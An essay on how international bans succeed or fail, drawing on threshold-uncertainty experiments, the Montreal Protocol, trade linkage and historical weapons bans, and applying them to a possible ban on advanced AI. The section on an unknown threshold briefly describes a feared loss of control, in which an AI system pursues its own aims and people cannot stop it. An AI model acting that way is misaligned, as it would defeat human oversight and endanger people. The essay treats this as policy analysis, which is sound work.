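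Between the games with a certain threshold and those with the most uncertain one, the average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 to 15.8 chips, while the average contribution fell from 15.1 to 7.7. In a follow-up questionnaire, most players who knew the threshold said they had used pledges to signal what they would do, while most who faced a wide range said they had used them to encourage others to contribute. Ambitious promises are therefore poor evidence that states have escaped a prisoner's dilemma.

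The results for the 150 and 100-to-200 games come from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). As Barrett's model predicts, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not stop groups in that study from cooperating.

### What happens when the uncertainty shrinks

Scientists sometimes learn more about a threshold as it gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether an early warning partway through a game can rescue cooperation. They put 240 people from the University of Western Australia into groups of six and gave each player $40. In each of ten rounds, players could contribute $0, $2 or $4. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

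Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. At the start of the sixth round, some of these groups learned unexpectedly that the range had narrowed, either to within 30 percent of $120 ($84 to $156) or to within 10 percent ($108 to $132).

| What players knew | Average contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
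| Threshold certain | $119 | 90% |
| Wide uncertainty throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to within 30% | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to within 10% | $124 | 61% |

The 30 percent warning had essentially no effect. After the 10 percent warning, groups contributed significantly more in the second half of the game than groups without a warning. Their probability of avoiding catastrophe also rose from 42 to 61 percent, but with only ten groups in each version, that increase could easily be due to chance.

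Only two of the ten groups with the 10 percent warning reached $132, which would have removed all risk for just $22 from each player. Groups mostly aimed for $120, or $20 each, which left a 50 percent chance of disaster. They seem to have treated the middle of the range as the target, even though the total needed to prevent disaster might have been higher.

It is hard to say how far results from students playing for a few dozen euros apply to governments, since no experiment can reproduce the stakes of a national disaster. The players were also anonymous, had equal resources, and could not punish anyone or write a binding treaty. The instructions in Magdeburg did not mention climate change. Governments have experts, domestic opponents and long histories with one another, and some could do far more damage than others.

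The size of the effect also depended on the game. Wide uncertainty reduced the chance of success to almost nothing in Barrett and Dannenberg's one-shot game, but to 42 percent in Hurlstone and colleagues' ten-round version, in which players could watch one another's behavior. Since states also interact repeatedly, the one-shot results may understate their chance of success. The experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Barrett and Dannenberg correctly predicted where cooperation would break down before they ran the new games, which supports the underlying account of incentives. But the results don't imply that states will cooperate once scientists reduce an uncertainty to exactly 10 percent.

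### An unknown threshold for AI

The most feared AI catastrophe is a loss of control, in which a system pursues its own aims and people cannot stop it. Nobody knows at what level of capability this would happen. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, acknowledge that researchers don't even agree on a definition of superintelligence. The players in Magdeburg knew the exact range in which the threshold lay and the odds within it. AI developers know neither, so they cannot say how much restraint would be completely safe. On Barrett's account, this is close to the worst case for relying on fear of the catastrophe to enforce a ban. Each step forward may seem to add only a little risk in return for an immediate benefit.

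However, the dividing line in this model depends on the size of the loss as well as the width of the range. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have moved from 15.8 chips to about 158, and even the 100-to-200 game would have become a coordination problem. A government that expected loss of control to kill most of its own citizens might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty about when it would happen, but its rivals would also have to expect a loss that large.

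AI also differs from climate change in that a single system might be enough to cross the threshold, in which case restraint by nine developers would not offset recklessness by the tenth. A frontier developer therefore can't assume its next step makes little difference, as a small country might with its emissions. It has a strong reason to stop if the others have stopped, but if they haven't, its restraint may achieve little, so it may as well race. That resembles a trust game, and it makes confidence in the other developers more important.

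States could try to replace the unknown threshold with a limit they choose themselves, as they did in climate negotiations. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments agreed that warming should stay below 2°C and presented this as the scientific view. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists had not identified 2°C as the point where danger begins. A year later, negotiators were already discussing 1.5°C.

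An agreed line can help members coordinate by defining what counts as compliance. It could also make cheating easier to recognize, especially if it limited something measurable, such as training compute. But crossing it wouldn't cause a disaster unless it happened to match the real threshold, so members would have to penalize violations themselves. The Magdeburg game shows that this penalty need not be enormous. With a threshold between 140 and 160 chips, a selfish player saved only €0.20 by holding back an expensive chip, after allowing for the extra risk of catastrophe. A reliable fine of slightly more than €0.20 per missing chip would have made full contribution an equilibrium. With a threshold between 100 and 200, the fine would have had to exceed €0.80.

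For an AI ban to hold, states would have to detect a breach and agree to punish it while they still could. They would also have to set the limit below the entire range where they suspect control might be lost. The Australian players rarely paid $2 each for that safety margin, and for governments it could mean giving up valuable systems that later turn out to have been safe.

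## How the ozone treaty made joining worthwhile

A ban needs penalties that its members are willing to impose. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, found such a penalty. Members later added payments for countries that could not afford to comply. Every country has since joined. By 2021, world consumption of the chemicals had fallen to 1.35 percent of its 1986 level, according to *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*.

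### The chemicals and their makers

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used to cool refrigerators, propel the spray from aerosol cans, expand plastic foam and clean circuit boards. They were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

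Scientific alarm about ozone loss rose and fell before the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air* that the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an ozone loss of 16 percent, then lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent in the early 1980s, and pressure for regulation eased. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Researchers still disagreed about its cause when governments adopted the treaty in September 1987. Aircraft measurements linked the hole to chlorine almost immediately afterwards.

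Few companies made CFCs. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists 20 reporting companies, or 18 after leaving out one that had stopped production in 1977 and counting DuPont and its Canadian arm as one. Those 18 made about 84 percent of the world's output of the two main CFCs. The share is approximate because the association estimated Soviet output by assuming it grew 18 percent a year.

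The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to produce CFCs. CFCs are usually said to have made up 3 percent of its sales, but that figure comes from advocacy groups such as the Rapid Transition Alliance and is less certain. At Hoechst, the largest German producer, the share was only 0.5 percent, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). Losing CFCs would therefore have done these firms only limited harm.

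### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont fought regulation through the 1970s, but it also spent about $70 million looking for substitutes that would be permitted under a ban and provide most of the benefits of CFCs. By the end of the decade it had identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. When the political pressure eased, DuPont stopped funding the work.

Meanwhile, CFCs became a poor business. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, and Maxwell and Briscoe say American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market as a result. The industry had too many factories, and prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. The substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the money and engineering skill to make them. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase because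 the coolant was a small part of the price. A worldwide ban would therefore let DuPont sell its more profitable substitutes without competition from cheaper CFCs.

In September 1986 DuPont endorsed a worldwide limit on CFCs. European producers suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough. These producers still had a large market to lose because their governments had rejected the American approach to aerosols, and they would accept limits only if output could keep growing for a while. The treaty was a compromise that, according to a Clinton White House account, required members to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and halve it by 1998.

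In March 1988, after a scientific panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Hoechst followed, and in April 1989 it set a target of stopping by 1995. Germany then pressed the other members of the European Community to go further. In 1989 the Community and the United States endorsed a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1990 the treaty's members adopted that goal in London.

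The substitutes were less ready than this history can make them sound. CNN Money (1988) reported that many of the most promising candidates were five to ten years from reaching the market. Stephen Andersen, who worked on the problem at the US Environmental Protection Agency, hosted an event on alternatives in Montreal before the signing. He told Inside Climate News, in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, that company representatives disclosed so little that it "was almost a joke". Industry thought it had blocked the treaty. Once governments signed, companies reviewed what they had and found much more than they expected.

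Many of the best alternatives to CFCs came from outside the chemical industry. Electronics firms had called the solvent CFC-113 essential, but they switched to other cleaning methods or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European aerosol makers chose hydrocarbons, which turned out to be cheaper than the replacement the chemical industry was offering.

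### The trade ban and the fund

Limiting CFCs in only some countries could have led factories to move to others. The treaty guarded against this mainly by banning trade between members and non-members in CFCs and in products containing them, such as refrigerators. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the threat to restrict trade was credible because members themselves wanted to stop production from moving abroad. Members never had to carry out the threat. Negotiators also planned to restrict trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them, until experts judged this impractical.

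Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem, and many wanted cheap refrigeration. The treaty gave those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person an extra ten years to comply. One game-theoretic analysis, *Who will win the ozone game?*, argues that this grace period made the agreement less stable and that developing countries could have bargained for more compensation for taking part.

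India at first refused to join the treaty because it planned to expand its production and use of CFCs. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover poorer countries' compliance costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. When India joined in 1992, it faced a shrinking export market if it stayed out, and joining made it eligible for payments from the fund.

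### A tipping point

An invented example shows how a trade ban can change a country's decision to join a treaty. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and each one that joins loses 3 units by complying with the treaty. A country that stays out avoids that loss but loses 0.05 units of trade for each country that joins.

| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Cheaper choice |
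|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | Stay out |
| 30 | 3 | 1.5 | Stay out |
| 60 | 3 | 3 | No difference |
| 61 | 3 | 3.05 | Join |
| 99 | 3 | 4.95 | Join |

Joining the treaty becomes worthwhile once it has more than 60 members. No country wants to join first, and none wants to leave once every country has joined, so zero membership and full membership are both Nash equilibria, as in a trust game.

Suppose the ban also protects every country, inside or outside, by 0.1 units for each member. If every country joined, each would gain 10 units of protection and give up 3 units, so all of them would prefer this to no ban. The difficulty is getting more than 60 countries to join.

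A minimum-participation clause can solve this. Suppose the treaty binds nobody until 65 countries have ratified it. A country then risks nothing by ratifying early, because it has no obligations if too few others follow. Once 65 have ratified, each member gives up 3 units and gets 6.5 units of protection. Each outsider loses 3.25 units of trade, which is more than the 3 it would give up as a member, so the remaining 35 countries will want to join too.

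Negotiators have to choose the required number of ratifications carefully. If the clause required only 20, each member would give up 3 units to avoid a trade loss of 0.95, so it would do better to leave. If the clause required all 100, any one country could block the treaty.

The actual treaty's threshold for taking effect depended on countries' CFC consumption as well as their number. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that the treaty would take effect once 11 countries with at least two-thirds of world CFC consumption had approved it. Size mattered because losing access to the American market would hurt an outsider far more than losing access to a small country's market.

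### When tying trade to a ban fails

In the example above, outsiders do not retaliate. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) analyzes what happens if they do. In the paper's model, countries that help supply a shared benefit, such as a stable climate, trade freely with one another and impose tariffs on the rest, which respond with tariffs of their own.

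Let N be the number of countries, F what a country saves by not doing its share, and G what it gains from free trade with one partner. If k other countries have joined, a country that joins gets free trade with those k. If it stays out, it gets free trade with the other N − 1 − k outsiders, and it also saves F. It should therefore join if

Gk > G(N − 1 − k) + F,

or, rearranged,

k > (N − 1)/2 + F/(2G).

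The tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, because a country that joins the smaller bloc loses more trade than it gains. In the 100-country example, retaliation raises the tipping point from 60 to about 80. If the cost of compliance, F, is larger than G(N − 1), the value of free trade with every other country (4.95 units in the example), no number of members makes joining worthwhile. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and threats to restrict trade don't change that.

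Barrett and Dannenberg tested the favorable cases on students in Germany, who played in groups of five and voted several times on whether to link trade to the shared benefit. In some groups, a single vote was enough to impose the link on everyone. In others, the link took effect only if the number of players voting for it passed the tipping point, and those players then had to contribute.

When the gains from trade were small, all 20 groups in the single-vote version tried linking, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. In the version with the minimum vote and the commitment, only three-quarters of groups tried linking, but all of those succeeded. By the last phase, linked groups in the single-vote version made 72 percent of the possible contributions, while those in the other version made 100 percent. Larger gains from trade made linking much safer in the single-vote version, where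 15 of the 19 groups that tried it did well.

Single-vote groups rarely recovered after failing to coordinate. In 15 of 18 such cases, they either kept failing or gave up on linking. A powerful state that starts imposing penalties before it has enough partners may therefore leave a ban worse off than if it had waited.

### The breach of 2018

In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that CFC-11, once widely used to make foam, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Treaty members had reported no production since 2010, so someone had to be making it illegally. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* puts the rise in emissions at about 30 percent, or 15,000 tonnes a year, which is roughly 4 percent of world production in 1974, the peak year in the manufacturers' figures.

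Air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped researchers locate the source. Eastern China accounted for around 60 percent of the increase, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, and the origin of the rest is less clear. Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level, without other members imposing trade sanctions.

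The breach had probably lasted about six years when scientists exposed it. The damage was limited, and in its 2022 assessment the treaty's scientific panel still expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. A six-year delay in detection could defeat a ban on an AI system that needs to be built only once.

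### Weighing the explanations

Researchers variously credit the treaty's success to the small number of producers, profitable substitutes, payments, and a willingness to revise the rules as knowledge improved. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* acknowledges uncertainty about how much the treaty accelerated the fall in emissions. American consumer companies began dropping CFC sprays in 1975, before any federal ban, so part of the decline would have happened anyway.

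CFC use was growing again by the mid-1980s. Sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales, and the industry expected use to keep growing several percent a year indefinitely. This is good evidence that regulation made a large difference, though it does not separate the treaty's effect from that of national laws.

The treaty probably needed substitutes for CFCs, since it is hard to imagine governments giving up refrigeration. But possible substitutes were not enough on their own. DuPont had some in the late 1970s and shelved them when regulation seemed unlikely. The ozone hole best explains the treaty's timing, because it revived the threat of strict American rules, which made an international treaty look attractive to American companies.

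Trade penalties and payments better explain why membership became universal. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Ulrich Wagner (2015), who found that early adoption by some countries caused others to follow because of the trade restriction. India's case fits this account but doesn't establish which inducement mattered more, because both were in place when it joined.

If this reading is right, alarming evidence would not be enough for an AI ban. Governments would also have to find a way to keep the burden of compliance low for the leading developers and make staying out a disadvantage for everyone else.

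### Narrow AI as a substitute

The closest equivalent to a new refrigerant would be narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or spotting tumors in scans. If narrow systems could provide most of the medical and economic benefits of AI, banning more general systems would mean giving up much less. Companies with good narrow products might support a ban, since it would remove their strongest competitor. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's alliance with environmentalists as a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and a similar coalition could form in support of an AI ban.

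The main objection is that generality is much of what customers pay for. A refrigerator owner wants cold food and doesn't care which gas provides it, but a company that buys a general AI system wants it to handle work for which nobody has built a special tool. One commenter on *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a forum post whose author claims no expertise, asks whether any hugely profitable technology has been banned without an alternative that kept at least 90 percent of its value; the ozone treaty is not an example.

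Even 90 percent of the performance might not satisfy an army, because a slightly worse military system may lose to a better one, while a slightly less efficient refrigerator still keeps food cold. Another commenter worries that there is no clear line between safe narrow systems and risky general ones, which would give developers an incentive to keep making their systems a little more general.

Substitutes can also be dangerous. Hydrofluorocarbons replaced many CFCs and spared the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to agree in 2016 to limit them too. Similarly, a narrow AI system that designs viruses or breaks into computers would be dangerous even though it isn't general.

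Still, Andersen's account is a reason not to dismiss the idea just because today's substitutes look inadequate. Companies had little reason to look hard for alternatives to CFCs until they believed the ban was coming.

### Access to chips and markets

Members of an AI ban could refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members, or bar them from selling AI products in members' markets. As with the ozone treaty's trade ban, members would gain from carrying out the threat. Cutting off chips would punish an outsider and also make it harder for that outsider to build the forbidden system, which would make members somewhat safer. Most countries have little chance of building the most advanced AI themselves and would lose a lot if excluded, so joining could easily be worthwhile for them.

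The countries that matter most are harder to persuade. A government that expects advanced AI to bring lasting military dominance may value that dominance more than all its foreign trade in chips and AI services. Barrett and Dannenberg's condition for success would then fail. A state that makes its own chips also has less to fear from losing access to other countries' chips. It could supply other outsiders too, and a rival bloc with its own chips and models would make staying out much easier.

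Members might also hesitate to use the penalty, because chip makers would lose sales and the target could withhold minerals or components in return. Barrett observes that punishments typically become less credible as they get more severe. He also warns that adding penalties can lead parties to weaken the rules so that nobody is punished.

### Shared benefits

Members could instead reward restraint by giving one another access to the best permitted models, computing power or medical discoveries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers members peaceful nuclear technology. For a poor country with no AI industry, access to AI and its benefits might be worth far more than a remote chance of building its own advanced system.

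The Multilateral Fund could pay the extra cost of a factory that used a different chemical, which accountants could estimate. Compensating countries for giving up advanced AI would be harder, because they would mostly lose things nobody has built yet, and governments would disagree wildly about what those things would be worth. There is also no richer group of countries to compensate the United States or China, so both would have to be satisfied with mutual restraint.

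Payments can also reward the wrong behavior. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, rich countries could buy credits from projects that cut emissions in poorer ones. Barrett cites an estimate that some refrigerant manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a waste gas as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more of both. If members paid governments to close advanced AI projects, some governments might start projects to be paid for closing them.

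Sharing the technology is also risky, because a member that receives powerful models and chips for peaceful purposes is better prepared to break out of the ban later.

### Sabotage as a penalty

Some strategists would rely on a harsher penalty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its efforts, through cyberattacks on training runs or, if those fail, physical attacks on data centers. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

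The threat of sabotage could influence the states that trade penalties can't. It needs no vote or court, and a government that feared permanent defeat would have a strong motive to act. Unlike a tariff, which only makes the owner poorer, sabotage also destroys or delays the dangerous system.

But the threat has to work very reliably if the prize is large. In the earlier breakout example, rivals needed more than about a 78 percent chance of stopping a state in time to deter it from seeking a prize of 100 points. If they have a 90 percent chance of noticing the project in time and an 80 percent chance of wrecking it once they notice, they stop it only 72 percent of the time. That would be enough if the attack also did enough extra damage to cut the value of a failed attempt from 10 points to zero, because the required chance would then fall to 70 percent.

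More destructive attacks deter better, but they are also more likely to start a war. A government that expects to be attacked will hide its data centers or move them underground, which makes its projects harder to monitor and its rivals more nervous. Rivals may also mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance. And a state that is racing can use sabotage to hold others back, so an attack doesn't prove that the victim was cheating.

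Sabotage also doesn't reward a state for holding back. Without an agreement, a government cannot be sure how much restraint would keep it safe from attack. A treaty with a clear limit would at least give both sides the same standard for how much is enough.

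## Weapons bans and military value: blinding lasers, poison gas, submarines and bombing

The ozone treaty let its members keep their refrigerators while they gave up one family of chemicals. Weapons bans also depend heavily on what states can keep. A weapon's military value is how much a state would lose by giving it up and relying on the alternatives it still has. Suppose a laser that permanently blinds enemy gunners would disable 90 out of 100 of them during an attack. An army with no other way to stop the gunners would lose a lot by giving up this laser. But if it could use a weaker laser that dazzles 85 of them for a few minutes, a ban would leave only five more gunners in action.

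### What makes a weapon easier to ban

The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof each compared past attempts to restrict weapons, and Scharre and Lamberth summarize their findings. Watts uses six criteria. States resist rules on weapons that are effective, that their forces already use widely, or that cause wounds army doctors know how to treat. Public notoriety makes a weapon easier to restrict, while novelty has had mixed effects. Powerful states often try to suppress weapons that disrupt the existing order but rarely succeed.

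Crootof, who looked only at bans, lists eight factors that make one more likely to succeed. Four concern the weapon: it causes needless suffering, cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, has shown little military use, or does nothing that other weapons can't do. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, builds on an earlier rule, has public support, and attracts enough countries, including the ones that make the weapon. Watts and Crootof both treat the weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

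Scharre and Lamberth's own model has two parts. The first is desirability, or how much states want to restrain a weapon. States weigh its military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians, threats to the political order, and the risk of provoking a war or an arms race. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but they are so effective that nuclear-armed states have not agreed to give them up. States also want restraint to be mutual. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in wartime, fear of retaliation restrains armies much more than fear of condemnation.

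The second part of the model, feasibility, is whether restraint can last. States need a clear line between what a rule allows and forbids, and their forces must be able to follow the rule in battle. Each state must also be able to check whether the others are complying, through inspections or its own intelligence. Agreement is easier when fewer states have to take part.

Earlier rules and the passage of time affect both parts. The modern bans on chemical and biological weapons built on an ancient taboo against poison, for example, while improvements in aircraft made bombing harder to give up. A rule's legal status seems to matter little, since states have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept some unwritten understandings.

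### Blinding lasers

By 1995, lasers that could blind soldiers were close to battlefield use. The US Army was developing one that fitted on a rifle, and a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser for injuring or dazzling enemy soldiers' eyes.

That year, states adopted Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The protocol prohibits using lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. It also prohibits transferring such lasers, but not making them.

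Armies can still legally use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, and lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or attack optical equipment. A laser aimed at a tank's gunsight does not breach the ban if it happens to blind the gunner.

Scharre and Lamberth found that no military had fielded blinding lasers by 2022, although many could have built them. They attribute this partly to how little militaries lose from the ban, since a dazzler can still stop an enemy soldier for long enough to matter in a fight. They also find the ban's logic strange, because killing the same soldier is legal.

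The wording of a ban probably helps too, because a rule about what a weapon is designed to do can survive changes in technology better than a technical limit can. In 1868, European states banned exploding bullets by prohibiting explosive projectiles that weighed less than 400 grams. Armies now routinely use small grenades and other ammunition that violate the weight limit, but they still generally avoid bullets meant to explode inside a person.

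The ban on blinding lasers is good evidence that states will comply with a narrow rule that still allows them a close substitute. It is less clear that the ban changed much, because armies with dazzlers, which impair vision only temporarily, might have had little interest in blinding lasers anyway.

### Poison gas

At a conference in The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. When the First World War began, France tried tear gas grenades, which did little in the open air. Germany fired 3,000 shells filled with a chemical irritant in October 1914 and 18,000 tear gas shells in January 1915, but neither attack worked.

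On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine toward the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured 6,000 French troops and caused a panic. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the 1899 declaration covered only projectiles and that it had released the gas from cylinders. A few months later Britain released chlorine from cylinders too, and soon both sides were firing gas shells.

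The loophole gave Germany an excuse, but closing it would probably not have saved the ban, since Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Both sides were desperate to break the stalemate and did not yet know how useful gas would be. Germany also feared that France would use gas first. False reports in American newspapers about a French gas shell may have increased that fear.

Gas had little effect on the outcome of the war. It killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead, and caused few deaths among troops with protective equipment.

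The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, regardless of the delivery method. Many states declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas against them, so in practice they promised only not to use it first.

In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, yet none made significant use of gas on the battlefield. Britain planned to use it if Germany invaded, but mainly against ports the Germans had captured, because explosives would work better on the beaches. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that each side expected gas to bring retaliation without much military advantage. The situation between states that both had gas resembled a trust game.

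This restraint did not protect people who could not retaliate. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust. Egypt used gas in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s. Syria's government used it against civilians before and after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors.

The Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s fits the pattern less well. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used gas extensively, although historians dispute Iran's part. If Scharre and Lamberth are right, the prospect of retaliation doesn't always prevent a gas war.

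### Submarines

States never agreed to ban submarines. Russia proposed a ban in 1899, but the other delegates were divided and the conference voted it down. Submarines therefore had to follow the existing rules of naval war. Under those rules, a warship could stop an enemy merchant ship and sometimes sink it, but it first had to give a warning and make sure the crew was safe.

A submarine that obeyed this rule gave up stealth, its main advantage. It was very vulnerable on the surface and had no room for another ship's crew.

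At the start of the First World War, German submarines mostly complied with the rules on attacking merchant ships. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their crews to fire on pursuing submarines and ram any that surfaced, which made compliance much more dangerous. In 1915 the United States proposed that both sides limit submarine attacks on merchant ships. Germany accepted, but Britain refused. That May, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. After several periods of restraint, Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare against Britain in January 1917, and the United States entered the war in April.

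After World War I, Britain proposed a complete ban on submarines. France and others objected, and treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rule. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to follow the rule, but Germany began making exceptions within weeks. In December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

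### Bombing cities

A 1907 convention prohibited attacks on undefended towns, but which towns counted as undefended was open to dispute. When the Second World War began, Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw and argued that this was legal because the city had defenses, and Poland could do little to retaliate.

Germany was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate. At first, both governments tried not to attack each other's civilians. In May 1940, German bombing killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain then began bombing oil, rail and industrial targets in German cities, but its bombers were too inaccurate to avoid hitting people nearby. On August 24, several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in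 response, and both sides were soon attacking cities deliberately.

Scharre and Lamberth explain why restraint on bombing collapsed while restraint on gas survived by using an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies can coordinate most easily on limits that are simple and conspicuous. "No gas" is such a limit. A rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, and the rules on bombing raised similar questions. The greater usefulness of bombing does not easily explain the difference, because bombing cities did not break civilian morale, and Scharre and Lamberth find no evidence that either government expected it to bring a quick surrender.

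Leaders could also keep gas in central stores, but they could not control where a lost crew dropped its bombs. A gas attack would have looked deliberate. The bombs on London were dropped by accident but also looked deliberate, so they were a kind of false alarm.

| Rule | What states could still do | How clear the line was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasers designed to blind (1995) | Dazzle soldiers, guide weapons | Clear | No military had fielded them by 2022 |
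| No gas in war (1925) | Use explosives, keep gas for retaliation | Very clear | Largely held between major powers in the Second World War, but not for weaker victims |
| Submarines must warn merchant ships | Attack warships without warning | Clear on paper, very hard to obey | Collapsed in both world wars |
| No bombing of civilians | Bomb military targets near them | Blurred | Collapsed in 1940 |

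### Do bans work only on weapons nobody needs?

Scharre and Lamberth accept that most successful bans cover weapons states don't need, but they think this is too simple an explanation for why bans last. Gas has real military value even against well-equipped troops because it forces them to fight in masks and protective suits, which make it harder to see, breathe, shoot accurately and move quickly. If military value were all that mattered, far more armies would use gas.

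Expanding bullets are another example. They flatten inside the body, so they are more likely to stop a person and less likely to pass through and hit someone else. Police forces and hunters use them for these reasons. States banned them in war in 1899, and armies have mostly complied. Armies can still use ordinary bullets, so they give up fairly little by complying.

The skeptic can also point out that gas is most useful against people without masks, and that governments have been most willing to use it against them. But since 1945, well-armed states have fought many wars against enemies that could not retaliate with gas, and most of those wars did not involve gas attacks. Stigma could explain this, but so could a belief that gas was not worth the trouble.

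The argument is hard to settle because people often judge military value after the fact. If armies stop using a weapon, observers may conclude that it was never much use. Forecasts are not very reliable either. In 1899, many delegates thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts. In the Second World War, gas had limited value, the enemy could retaliate, and a treaty prohibited its use, so we can't tell how much each contributed to restraint. Scharre and Lamberth think the treaty helped by providing a clear line but was not decisive.

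Their model fits these cases well, but they developed it from the same history, so the fit is not an independent test. The four cases give good reason to reject the view that any military value at all is enough to defeat a ban. However, none of them involved states giving up a weapon they thought would win a war.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the same convention that produced the laser protocol. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

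On November 21, 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, these states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the large arms producers that opposed them.

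The states also left open what the accord would prohibit. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text became weaker during the last night. At about 2 a.m., the draft no longer promised a treaty but still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions had disappeared.

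The United States was less obstructive than Russia. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, says that American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept but remained reluctant to agree to binding rules. They had proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. Some military powers argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

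The United States and Russia had already weakened an earlier draft in September. Tan (2026) relays the Washington Post's account of those talks in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua. Their diplomats pushed to delete requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that people review targets chosen by AI before a strike.

A 2023 Pentagon directive contains similar requirements, so the American position partly reflects a reluctance to accept outside rules. But the United States may also be about to loosen its own rules. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in June 2026, and Tan notes that the government had not published the new version by late September.

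China's position is less clear. Bot Mutiny includes it among the countries that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol, which could mean anything from enthusiasm to a lack of objection. Supporting a protocol might also require China to give up very little. In 2018 it proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that covered only systems few armies would want, with several extreme features such as being impossible to stop once started.

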